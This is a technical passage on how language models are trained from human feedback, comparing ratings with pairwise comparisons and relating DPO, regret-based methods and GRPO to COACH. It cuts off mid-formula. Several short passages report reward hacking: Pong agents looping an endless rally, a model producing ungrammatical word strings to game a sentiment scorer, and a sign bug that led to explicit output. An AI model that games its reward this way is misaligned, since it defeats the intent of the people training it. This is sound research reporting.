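Suppose the original model gives a certain bad response once in a thousand attempts, and the reward model scores it half a point above all the others, which receive equal scores. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, the bad response would appear about 13% of the time after training, and with β at 0.05, about 96% of the time. Training usually stops before the bad response becomes this common, but a small scoring error can still have a large effect when the penalty is weak.

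Christiano and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The early comparisons covered only part of what makes good play. A program that knew the true score supplied the labels in this test, so human error was not the cause. The researchers concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

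Language models can fail in a similar way. Ziegler and colleagues trained one to maximise the score from a program that recognised positive product reviews. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, it produced ungrammatical strings of words such as "instantly" and "easily". The penalty kept the text readable but also limited how far the score could rise.

A trainer watching the endless rally could start criticising it at once. A frozen reward model, however, would keep giving it the same mistaken score until people judged some of the new behaviour and the researchers retrained the model. More frequent batches shorten this delay but bring back some of the problems of online collection.

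Fresh labels are no protection if the program applies them incorrectly. In Ziegler and colleagues' work, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. It also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the text remained fluent. Because labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon produced only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggest giving every labeller a way to stop the process, like the cord that workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull. The TurtleBot's trainer would probably have noticed a reversed button within a few presses and could have switched the robot off.

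## Why comparisons replaced numerical scores

Most developers who train language models on human judgement ask labellers to compare responses rather than score each one. Collecting feedback in batches does not require this, because a batch can contain scores as easily as comparisons, and a reward model can learn from either.

One person trained the TurtleBot with one behaviour in mind, so nobody else had to agree on what a +1 meant. A labelling project for a language model may employ dozens of people to judge summaries, advice or stories for accuracy, coverage and style all at once. The reward model learns from all their judgements, so a 7 from one labeller has to mean roughly the same as a 7 from another.

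### Ratings from 1 to 10

In an early version of their project, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to rate texts from 1 to 10. Ratings can give a reward model more information than choices do. If all ten ratings are equally common, each carries 3.3 bits, compared with 2 bits for picking the best of four texts. But people struggled to make such fine distinctions consistently. Two good labellers could also put texts in a similar order but use different parts of the scale, so the researchers had to normalise the ratings. Careless workers were hard to catch, because someone who gave everything a 7 or an 8 could look reliable if most other ratings were 7s and 8s.

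The ratings also drifted during training, as labellers adjusted to the changing model's texts. This drift resembles the policy-dependent feedback in the virtual-dog study, although Ziegler and colleagues give no figures for the drift. In tests with artificial labels, comparisons were almost as useful as exact scores, so switching to them seemed to have little downside.

Christiano and colleagues had chosen comparisons for a similar reason: they found that people made them much more consistently than they gave scores. They also tested both kinds of feedback without human error, using a program that knew the true reward and either compared two clips or reported the exact total for each. Comparisons worked much better in the simulated robotics tasks, so part of their advantage does not depend on human raters. This was probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that the reward model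 had difficulty predicting them. In the Atari games, where the researchers kept little more than the sign of each reward, neither kind was consistently better.

### How often labellers agree

Comparisons are noisy too. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, while random guessing would produce 25%. They agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time on positive style and 46% on Reddit summaries. (An appendix gives 44% and 38% for these, and lists 38% and 46% as the agreement between labellers. On either version, the hired labellers matched the researchers much less often than the researchers matched one another.)

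All four texts often came from the same model, so they could differ only slightly. Most also had some fault. A labeller might know that one summary was inaccurate and another left out an important point, but still have to decide which fault was worse. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking people to describe a problem instead. Two people who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both are real.

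Annotators in recent projects have also disagreed when comparing responses. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people judged each of 400 pairs of replies from dementia-care conversations. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.78 for one of the easier match-ups. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three annotators compared the same 150 pairs of responses from two versions of a model. Two annotators chose one version more often, by 77 to 58 and 82 to 51, and the third chose the other more often, by 70 to 68. Neither project asked the same people for comparable scores, so these figures cannot show whether scores would have been better or worse.

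### Removing the labeller's baseline

Comparisons have a particular advantage when labellers judge a model against what they have come to expect from it. Suppose a labeller's score for response y to prompt x works like an advantage:

f(x, y) = Q(x, y) − b(x)

Here Q is the quality of the response and b is the labeller's baseline, the quality they expect from the model on that prompt. If the same labeller scores two responses to the same prompt, the baseline cancels:

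f(x, y₁) − f(x, y₂) = Q(x, y₁) − Q(x, y₂)

Take two responses with qualities of 7 and 5, and two labellers who are used to different models:

| Labeller | Baseline | Score for the better response | Score for the worse response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to a weak model | 4 | +3 | +1 | 2 |
| Used to a strong model | 9 | −2 | −4 | 2 |

Both labellers prefer the same response by the same margin. But if a company sends each response to only one of them, the labeller with high expectations might score the better response −2 while the other scores the worse one +1. The reward model would then learn the wrong order.

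The same thing can happen when one person's baseline changes over time, which is why Deep COACH's stored praise could become misleading. But in the example with Q values of 0, 5 and 10, the middle action was always 5 points better than the worst one, so a stored comparison between those two would have stayed correct. This makes it safer to combine comparisons from different batches than to combine scores. (People may instead judge a response by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible one, but that standard also cancels when both responses answer the same prompt.)

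Language models suit comparison because they can answer the same prompt twice, whereas a robot's trainer normally sees only one action in each situation. Christiano and colleagues' clips generally began in different situations, which they acknowledge makes people's choices harder to interpret. For example, people might prefer a clip of a robot walking badly on level ground to one of a robot recovering well from a stumble.

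*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports better results from comparing responses to different prompts than from comparing responses to the same one, which seems to contradict this argument. But those tests used labels from an existing reward model, whose baseline did not change as a person's might.

### What does not cancel

Subtracting one response's score from another's does not remove differences in scale between labellers. If one labeller scores two responses +3 and +1, another who uses numbers twice as large might give +6 and +2, a difference of 4 instead of 2. Asking only which response is better solves this, but it also discards any real difference in how strongly people feel.

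Labellers also still apply different standards when they compare responses. Suppose one response gets 9 for accuracy and 4 for brevity, and another gets 6 and 8. A labeller who weights the two qualities equally prefers the second response, by 7 to 6.5. One who gives accuracy 80% of the weight prefers the first, by 8 to 6.4.

Such differences can be consistent enough for a reward model to learn. *TIGER* (2026), a project on generating research ideas, trained a separate reward model for each of its judges, who were two PhD researchers, each rating 2,000 ideas, and three language models. The reward model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings predicted Haiku's judgements 9 percentage points better than the one trained on GPT-5.6 Terra's ratings did. Training a model for each judge restores one of TAMER's conditions, but a product with millions of users usually needs a reward model that serves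 many people.

Comparisons remove the baseline from policy-dependent feedback, but they don't remove the labeller's expectations about later turns, because Q depends on what the model will do next. Suppose a direct answer is worth 5, while a clarifying question is worth 8 if the model will make good use of the reply and 3 if it won't. A labeller used to a weak model will choose the direct answer, and one used to a strong model will choose the question.

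### The logistic comparison model

The reward-model training described earlier relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

The Elo system for rating chess players similarly uses the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one will beat the other.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so it treats +3 and +1 the same as −2 and −4. A reward model trained on the choices therefore cannot distinguish a pair of good responses from a pair of bad ones. Lambert warns in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that the chosen response may be wrong and merely better than the alternative. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), labellers could mark "Neither response is valid", but the researchers left those judgements out of the training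 data.

Comparisons lose the overall level of the scores, but choosing the best model does not require it. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change which language model is best overall. The level still matters when a developer is deciding whether a model is good enough to release.

A single choice also doesn't show how strong the preference is. The formula estimates strength from how often people choose each response, but most datasets compare each pair only once. Even with many comparisons, frequency can be misleading. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. The formula would treat the two improvements as equally important.

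Comparisons don't record how much better one response is than another, which becomes a problem when training improves some responses at the expense of others. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one model is better by 100 points on a medical prompt, and another is better by 0.2 points on each of two other prompts. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only choices can always identify the best model, because two people can make the same choices on every prompt and still disagree about which prompts matter most.

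The formula can also give the same result for disagreement as for weak preference. If 60% of labellers strongly prefer one response and 40% strongly prefer the other, it produces a difference of 0.4, the same as if everyone slightly preferred the first. Careless answers have a similar effect, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time.

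### Ratings and comparisons of translations

An experiment on machine translation had already cast doubt on the idea that comparisons are more reliable than numerical scores. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, used 800 translations of sentences from TED talks, in 400 pairs. Sixteen students rated each translation from 1 to 5, and 14 others judged the pairs and could say they had no preference. Both groups saw some items twice so that the researchers could check whether each person's answers were consistent.

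| Measure | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after standardising each rater's scores | 0.28 | Not applicable |
| The same, keeping only the more self-consistent raters | 0.51 (8 raters) | 0.39 (5 raters) |
| Agreement of raters with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Correlation between the reward model's scores and translation quality | 0.22 | 0.13 |
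| Quality of the trained system's translations (BLEU) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

Agreement is again on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Raters agreed with their own earlier judgements more often when making comparisons than when giving ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also found comparisons slightly easier. Standardising the ratings corrected for people who generally rated high or low, and there is no equivalent correction for comparisons. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, and the system scored 27.0 before this training.

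Ratings were not better on every measure. When the researchers removed the most disputed translations instead of the least consistent raters, agreement was 0.35 for comparisons and 0.32 for ratings. The reward models were weak in both cases, and ratings added little compared with the roughly 7 BLEU points that the researchers estimated reference translations could add.

Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that ratings, which were more reliable than comparisons, led to better learning. But the advantage may come from the extra information ratings contain, because they also produced a higher score (28.2 versus 27.8) when a program supplied perfectly consistent feedback. Either way, the results contradict the assumption that people can't give useful numerical scores for text.

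An earlier project had trained a translation system on star ratings from users of an e-commerce site, and the results were disappointing even though it had 148,000 of them. The researchers attributed this to unreliable ratings.

### The same test with a large language model

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA compared ratings and preferences more closely for modern reward models. Labellers rated both responses in each pair on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained versions of the same 70-billion-parameter model on each kind of feedback and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must pick the better of two responses.

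| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, without strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

The difference between ratings and weighted comparisons is too small to mean much. Ratings did well even though the benchmark consists of comparisons. However, labellers saw both responses when they rated them, so they may have scored the better one higher to mark the difference. Scores for responses shown one at a time might be less consistent.

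Ratings and comparisons also captured different things. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, labellers still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Filtering affected agreement more than the choice between ratings and comparisons did. Agreement on the original comparisons was only 0.49, but removing outlying judgements and pairs with no clear preference raised it to 0.88. Agreement on the helpfulness ratings was 0.79.

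### Scoring the difference

Whitfill and Slocum combined the two approaches by asking how much a labeller would pay to replace one response with the other. The answer scores the difference between the responses, so the labeller's baseline still cancels out but the strength of the preference remains. To correct for differences in scale, they divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation. Labellers reported that this took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better response.

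In one experiment, people gave both kinds of feedback, choices and the amounts they would pay, on responses to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the model the person preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. The results were less clear for a full chatbot. The version trained on amounts beat GPT-4 in 5.9% of comparisons on a standard benchmark, and the version trained on choices did so in 3.8%. The version trained on amounts did better on differences of substance but worse on differences of style. The payments were hypothetical, so the amounts may not match what people would really pay.

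### Clear questions and fixed standards

Several projects from 2026 suggest that agreement between raters depends heavily on what they score. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts scored chatbots' emotional-support replies for separately defined qualities. Their agreement was 0.80 on how much a reply soothed the user, 0.69 on how much it reframed the problem and 0.40 on how much it endorsed the user's view, though the last figure is very uncertain (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate the similarity of two responses from 1 to 5. The correlation between annotators was 0.69 for similarity of form and 0.45 for similarity of meaning. When annotators rated a pair again in reverse order, their rating never changed by more than one point.

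A rubric can provide such definitions for open-ended writing too. In the human evaluation for *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three annotators used a shared rubric to rate 100 responses from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities. The project also collected comparisons on another 30 pairs and analysed them separately.

Tests with language models as judges give mixed evidence on whether comparisons work better than scores. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that an assertive tone in the worse response misled models more when they compared responses than when they scored each one separately. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) reports 4.5 times less noise in comparisons than in scores, but its judge picked the better response only 55–64% of the time. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gave the judge a reference answer,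 which raised the accuracy of scores from 67.8% to 73.6% on average across 11 open models. These results may not apply to people, who have different biases.

Scores also remain useful after people have compared responses, because reinforcement learning needs a number for each response. A model can score 16 responses with 16 judgements, but comparing every pair takes 120. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on image generation, therefore trains its reward model partly on comparisons but scores images one at a time when training the generator. *IRPM* (2026) also learns to score single responses from comparisons, on the grounds that human scores cost more to collect at scale. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on rankings and keep ratings as additional information. Some ask people how strong their preference is but train only on which response they preferred.

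Numerical scores can therefore work in principle, but they work poorly when many people use the same scale differently and adjust their expectations as the model changes. Standardising ratings, defining each quality separately or scoring differences can reduce these problems. But all the successful tests with people used a fixed set of texts. None asked people to keep scoring a model while training changed it, which is when Ziegler and colleagues saw ratings drift and when cancelling the baseline should help most.

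## Advantages in language-model training

COACH treats a person's score as an advantage, and the usual RLHF sequence does not. Advantages are still common in language-model training, but none of the methods below keeps COACH's main idea of having a person supply them, as the TurtleBot's trainer did with each button press. Instead, researchers infer the advantages from people's choices between responses, or a program computes them from scores it already has.

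Similar formulas also don't prove that one method came from another. In this report, an idea counts as borrowed only if the researchers cite the older work, and otherwise it counts as a resemblance.

### Two ways to read a preference

When people compare clips of behaviour with several steps, researchers usually apply the logistic comparison model and assume that a clip's score is the sum of its rewards:

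P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(Σ₁ r(s, a) − Σ₂ r(s, a))

Here Σ₁ and Σ₂ add up the steps of each clip. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox and colleagues consider an alternative, in which people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour:

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(Σ₁ A*(s, a) − Σ₂ A*(s, a))

A* is the optimal advantage. The sum of a clip's optimal advantages, with the sign reversed, is its regret.

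Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches a ball six steps away. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the ball, and another shows it taking two steps away.

| Clip | Reward in the clip | Best return after the clip | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the ball | −2 | −4 | −6 | 0 |
| Away from the ball | −2 | −8 | −10 | 4 |

The rewards are equal, so the first formula predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The second predicts that 98% will choose the clip in which the robot approaches the ball, which is much more plausible.

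Knox and other researchers proposed the regret formula in 2022. They found that it fitted a set of real human preferences better than summed reward did, and that using it let an agent learn from fewer comparisons. The 2023 paper adds that regret does not describe every human preference.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Training a reward model means finding a function g whose sums predict people's choices. The training is the same however people make those choices, but what g represents depends on how they make them. If people judge by reward, g approximates the reward, and if they judge by regret, it approximates the optimal advantage. Researchers who call g a reward in the second case are mislabeling it.

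With an exact optimal advantage, the mistake would do no harm. In the doorway example, a robot that received the optimal advantages as rewards (0, −2 and −10) would still drive straight to the ball. The best action earns 0 in every state, so the best total from any state is also 0, and the robot has no need to look ahead. If each action has a certain result and there is no discounting, then

A*(s, a) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

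where s′ is the next state and V* is the value of a state under the best policy. This is a potential-based reward of the kind Ng and colleagues studied, with V* as the potential, so the best policy stays the same. Knox and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning would then be a waste of computation, since the agent could simply take the action with the highest g. A TAMER agent chooses its actions in the same way.

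A learned approximation is less safe because training does not force the best action's value to be 0. Adding a constant to g at every step doesn't change the predicted choice between two clips of equal length. If some loop has a positive total, an agent that maximizes total g will repeat the loop forever, as agents did when they maximized trainers' praise. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will hurry to end the task, even when it should keep going.

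Knox and colleagues tested these predictions in small grid worlds. In 90 of the worlds, they shifted g so that its highest value in each state was 0. Agents that added up g then did exactly as well as agents that picked the action with the highest g. Without the shift, the two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted the better method in 73 of those 75. In another test, a standard algorithm learned faster from the learned advantage than from the true reward.

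A program generated all the preferences in these tests using the regret formula, so the results show what would happen if people judged by regret, but not that people do. The tests also did not involve language models.

### The discount factor in a conversation

Developers usually treat each turn of a conversation as a bandit problem, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0 between turns. (The discount factor of 1 that Stiennon and colleagues used applied between the tokens of one summary.)

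A discount factor of 0 makes sense when the task ends with the response, but it is odd in a conversation. A reward function normally rates each step of a task, and the agent tries to maximise the total. Here the developers learn a reward function for a conversation and then ignore every reward after the first. They also can't justify this choice from their data, because each judged option contains only one response and the discount factor doesn't affect the first reward. The comparisons therefore lead to the same reward function whatever the factor, even though the factor can change which policy is best.

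The regret reading removes the oddity because, if labellers have already considered where a response will lead, g is an optimal advantage. The response with the highest g is then best for the whole conversation, so the discount factor makes no difference. Developers could keep the same code and change only the explanation. Knox, Stone and Breazeal used a similar argument in 2013 to justify TAMER's discount factor of 0.

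When two responses to the same prompt both end the task, the reward and regret formulas give the same predictions. The argument therefore matters only for longer interactions, where it relies on the strong assumption that labellers judge responses by their optimal advantage. In the earlier example, a direct answer is worth 5 and a clarifying question is worth 8 or 3, depending on how well the model uses the reply. The optimal advantage is calculated as if the model uses the reply well, so it is 0 for the question and −3 for the direct answer. A labeller who is used to a weak model will still choose the direct answer, and that choice does not reveal the optimal advantage.

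### Contrastive preference learning

If people's choices contain information about the optimal advantage, researchers can use that information to train the policy directly. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) shows how. It cites Knox's work on regret, and Knox is a co-author, so the idea is clearly borrowed from that work.

Their method assumes that the agent receives a bonus for keeping its choices varied. With the size of the bonus set by β, a known result links the best policy π* to the optimal advantage:

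A*(s, a) = β log π*(a | s)

Hejna and colleagues substitute this into the regret formula. Leaving out discounting, the probability that a person prefers the first clip becomes

σ(β Σ₁ log π(a | s) − β Σ₂ log π(a | s))

Training adjusts π until it predicts people's choices. If β is 1 and a policy gives one action a probability of 80% and another 15%, the formula predicts that 84% of people will prefer the first action (0.8 / 0.95). The method needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. It also fixes the problem of the arbitrary constant, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

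The researchers tested the method on six simulated tasks for a robot arm. A program supplied the preferences by estimating regret. When the policy received a description of the state and each clip appeared in only one comparison, the method beat earlier approaches on five of the six tasks. When the policy received camera images, the method trained about 1.6 times faster than the main alternative, which learned a reward function first.

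They also ran four tests with real human preferences, using 100 or 500 comparisons per test. The method scored highest by a wide margin in one test, came within about a point of the best in another, and scored below the best in the other two. It did worst on preferences from a single person who, the researchers learned, had followed preplanned rules. They suggest those preferences may not have reflected regret. Overall, the evidence for the method from human preferences is much weaker than the evidence from simulated ones.

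Hejna and colleagues left language models to future work and knew of no dataset of preferences over several turns of conversation. But they showed that direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the special case of their method where each clip is a single action and both clips start from the same situation.

### Advantages for single tokens

DPO trains a language model by minimising

−log σ(β log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)))

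where π and π₀ are again the model in training and the starting model. Researchers derived this formula by treating the whole response as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive it again with each token as an action. As in COACH's formula for whole responses, the logarithm splits into one term per token. Under the best policy, each term satisfies

β log(π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

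The right-hand side has the same form as the optimal advantage in the doorway example. DPO therefore implicitly assigns each token an advantage equal to β times the change in its log probability. Suppose β is 0.1 and a model is answering the question about Australia's capital. If training raises the probability of "Canberra" from 20% to 60%, that token's implied advantage is 0.11. If the probability of "Sydney" falls from 50% to 10%, its implied advantage is −0.16. These advantages can be positive because the penalty for drifting from the starting model stops even the best policy from always choosing the best token.

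Rafailov and colleagues also show that any language model's raw token scores, before conversion into probabilities, are the optimal Q values for some reward function. That function may not reflect what people want, so training still has to align it with their preferences. They report that DPO does a kind of credit assignment between tokens. They also got better results from DPO models by using beam search, which builds several likely responses in parallel and keeps the most probable ones.

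Inferring each token's advantage from comparisons of finished responses gives text a form of action-level feedback without anyone having to judge single tokens. But such a comparison constrains only the total advantage for each response, and that total can be divided among the tokens in many ways. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) raises the related objection that comparisons of whole responses do not model preferences between unfinished ones. A token's inferred advantage can therefore be wrong even when the model ranks the finished responses correctly.

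*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) rewrites the comparison model for tokens and shows that the result is equivalent to the regret formula. It uses this to derive a new training method that controls how far the model drifts from the starting model at each token.

### Regret and the policy that wrote the text

All of these methods assume that people compare behaviour with the best possible continuation. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, also take into account the model that wrote the text. Their method, regret-based preference optimisation (RePO), defines the regret of a step as

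V*(s) − Q^μ(s, a)

where μ is the policy that produced the text and Q^μ is the return to expect if μ continues. In the clarifying-question example, V* is 8. If μ wastes the user's reply, the question has a regret of 5 and the direct answer a regret of 3. If μ uses the reply well, the question's regret falls to 0. RePO can thus explain why a labeller's choice changes with the model.

This comes closer to COACH than the optimal advantage does. Reversing the sign gives Q^μ(s, a) − V*(s), and COACH allows the trainer to subtract from Q any quantity that, like V*, does not depend on the action. Leaving aside the drift penalty, this would be valid COACH feedback if μ were the policy in training. But Kim and colleagues cite contrastive preference learning and not TAMER or COACH, so the link with COACH is a resemblance, not a documented influence.

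To train a model, RePO gives each response a score and minimises −log σ(preferred score − rejected score). The score of a response is

Σₜ [β log(π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ)) − β Dₜ]

The first part is the same as in DPO. Dₜ measures how far μ departs from π over the rest of the response. RePO estimates Dₜ from the recorded text by averaging how much more likely μ was than π to generate each later part. When μ's probabilities are unknown, a simpler version assumes μ could only have generated the recorded text.

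For the chat experiments, four language models answered 16,000 prompts and GPT-5-mini scored the answers. For mathematics, a program checked whether answers were correct. No people supplied preferences for either, although the argument for RePO is based on how humans judge. Kim and colleagues compared RePO with DPO and four variants, including token-level DPO and KTO, which learns from responses labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. They ran the comparison on models with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters.

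| Test | Model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, adjusted for length) | 1.7B | 23.9% | 34.7% | 36.6% |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 1.7B | 23.4% | 30.4% | 27.1% |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 4B | 44.5% | 63.9% | 60.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.7B | 77.3% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4B | 87.9% | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.7B | 53.4% | 54.4% | 54.5% |
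| MATH (competition mathematics) | 4B | 56.7% | 67.4% | 65.5% |

RePO beat DPO on all seven tests in the table, but KTO beat RePO on four of them. The mathematics results probably also make RePO look better than it is. The researchers tuned the training settings only for their own method, and its final learning rate was ten times that of the others. Elsewhere in the paper, DPO scores 63.7% on MATH with the larger model, seven points more than in the main comparison. Token-level DPO did worse than ordinary DPO on both chat tests with the smaller model, so a theoretical link to regret doesn't guarantee better results.

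In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues cut the endings off correct solutions and added about 30,000 pairs in which the complete solution was preferred. With the smaller model, DPO's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.6% to 77.7%, while RePO's barely changed. They interpret this as evidence that RePO already favours finished solutions, as people do. The result is consistent with this interpretation, but DPO also had more room to improve.

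### Comparing responses within a group

The other main source of advantages is a program. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several responses to the same prompt, scores each one, subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Rᵢ is the score of response i. The score can come from a reward model or a program that checks the answer. Suppose four responses score 9, 7, 5 and 3. Their average is 6 and their standard deviation is 2.24.

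| Response | Score | Score minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 1.34 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 0.45 |
| C | 5 | −1 | −0.45 |
| D | 3 | −3 | −1.34 |

Training makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that every token in a response gets the same advantage. PPO normally trains a second network to estimate V, but using the group average instead makes that network unnecessary.

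A response's advantage depends on how good the model currently is. Earlier in training, response C might have appeared in a group with scores of 5, 3, 2 and 2, where its score of 5 would have given it an advantage of 1.63. Its advantage is now negative, much as the trainer in the COACH example praised the middle action and later criticised it. The advantage of a correct answer also shrinks as the model improves. When the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a correct answer's advantage is 1.73 if it is the only correct one of four, 0.58 if three are correct and 0 if all four are.

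### The same update from a different source

COACH changes the policy by α · f · ∇ log π(a | s). In its simplest form, with one update per group and no drift penalty, GRPO averages Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) over the group and multiplies the result by a step size. The two updates match term by term:

| Part of the update | COACH | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | α | Learning rate |
| Action | One movement | One whole response |
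| Signal | f, from a person | Aᵢ, from a program |
| Standard of comparison | The trainer's impression of the agent | The average score of the group |
| Direction of change | ∇ log π(a \| s) | ∇ log π(yᵢ \| x) |
| Scaling | The trainer chooses the size of the score | The program divides by the group's standard deviation |

GRPO resembles COACH because both derive from the policy gradient theorem, which MacGlashan and colleagues used to develop COACH. Thrampoulidis and colleagues present GRPO as a development of REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient by the raw reward, so with rewards of 0 and 1 it learns nothing from wrong answers, and its updates vary a lot from sample to sample. A later version, RLOO, subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group, which reduces this variation without changing the average update. *Asymmetric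 Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) likewise attributes such methods to the need for less variable updates and more stable training. Neither account mentions a human trainer, which suggests that GRPO was not derived from COACH.

RLOO satisfies COACH's convergence condition because it subtracts the average score of the other responses, which does not depend on the response being scored. With the scores in the table, its advantages are 4, 1.33, −1.33 and −4. The condition does not cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that this division makes the update a biased estimate of the gradient of the success rate. It also changes how much each problem counts. A problem that the model solves 10% of the time has 36% as much weight under RLOO, and 60% as much under GRPO, as one it solves half the time.

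### Advantages for single steps

GRPO penalizes the correct steps in a failed solution as much as the mistake. One alternative uses the automatic step labels described earlier, which record how often continuations from a step reach the right answer. Kim and colleagues argue that these labels are not really rewards, because they depend on what happens after the step.

A label is closer to a Q value, and subtracting the success rate before the step turns it into an advantage:

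A(step) = success rate after the step − success rate before it

If six of eight continuations starting just before a line succeed, and two of eight starting just after it succeed, the line has an advantage of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. Using the success rates as rewards would favour long solutions, since five steps at 0.75 add up to 3.75 and ten add up to 7.5. Using the differences avoids this because they always add up to the final success rate minus the initial one.

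When the model in training writes the continuations, the difference in success rates estimates the advantage, which COACH assumes a person supplies. The program can run the model's policy, whereas a human trainer would have to guess it. But the estimate is noisy. With a true success rate of 50% and eight continuations at each point, its standard error is 0.25, so most small mistakes would go unnoticed. A ten-step solution would also need about 80 extra continuations.

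### What recent "advantage shaping" changes

Some advantage shaping aims to improve Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem is correct. For a model that solves a problem with probability ρ, this is 1 − (1 − ρ)^K. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that training for Pass@K directly means multiplying each problem's usual gradient by

K(1 − ρ)^(K − 1)

With K at 4, the multiplier is 2.9 for a problem that the model solves 10% of the time and 0.03 for one that it solves 80% of the time. Problems that four attempts would almost certainly solve therefore have little effect on training. Chen and other researchers had instead adjusted GRPO's advantages by hand for a similar effect. Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that, with enough responses per problem, this adjustment also amounts to maximising a reward, a transformed version of Pass@K.

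*Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* describes AsymGRPO, which changes the advantage calculation to control entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability over tokens. AsymGRPO keeps the rest of the PPO-style objective.

Other methods try to give different tokens different advantages without labels for each step. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) uses the model's own gradients to estimate how strongly each token affects the final answer, and gives the influential tokens more weight. Across five models, average accuracy was 3.60% higher than with GRPO, and Pass@3 was 3.05% higher. However, a token that strongly influences the answer can still be a correct part of a failed solution, so the weights don't always show where the reasoning went wrong.

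## Feedback from users and from model judges

A program can't check whether a letter to a landlord has the right tone the way it can check a mathematical answer. But people who use a chatbot to write such a letter show what they think of it when they rate it, edit it, send it or complain about it. This behaviour gives developers constant feedback on the model people are using now, and they can train on it without paying labellers. Developers can also get frequent feedback by having a second language model judge the first one's work.

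Metz and colleagues distinguish explicit feedback, which people give deliberately, from implicit feedback, which a developer has to infer from what they do or say. Most signals from users are implicit, and all of them are ambiguous:

| What the user does | What a program records | What else it might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rates a response | Good or bad | The user disliked the news, not the answer |
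| Accepts or ignores a suggestion | Accepted or not | Something interrupted the user |
| Edits a draft | Both versions | The user added facts the model didn't have |
| Sends a correction | The message | The user has changed their mind |

### Ratings and KTO

A user who presses a thumbs-down button has usually seen only one response, whereas DPO and the usual reward model need two responses to the same prompt. KTO, a method from 2024, learns from single good-or-bad labels. Its full name is Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after two psychologists who argued that people judge gains and losses from a reference point. For each labelled response, KTO calculates

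s = log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) − z

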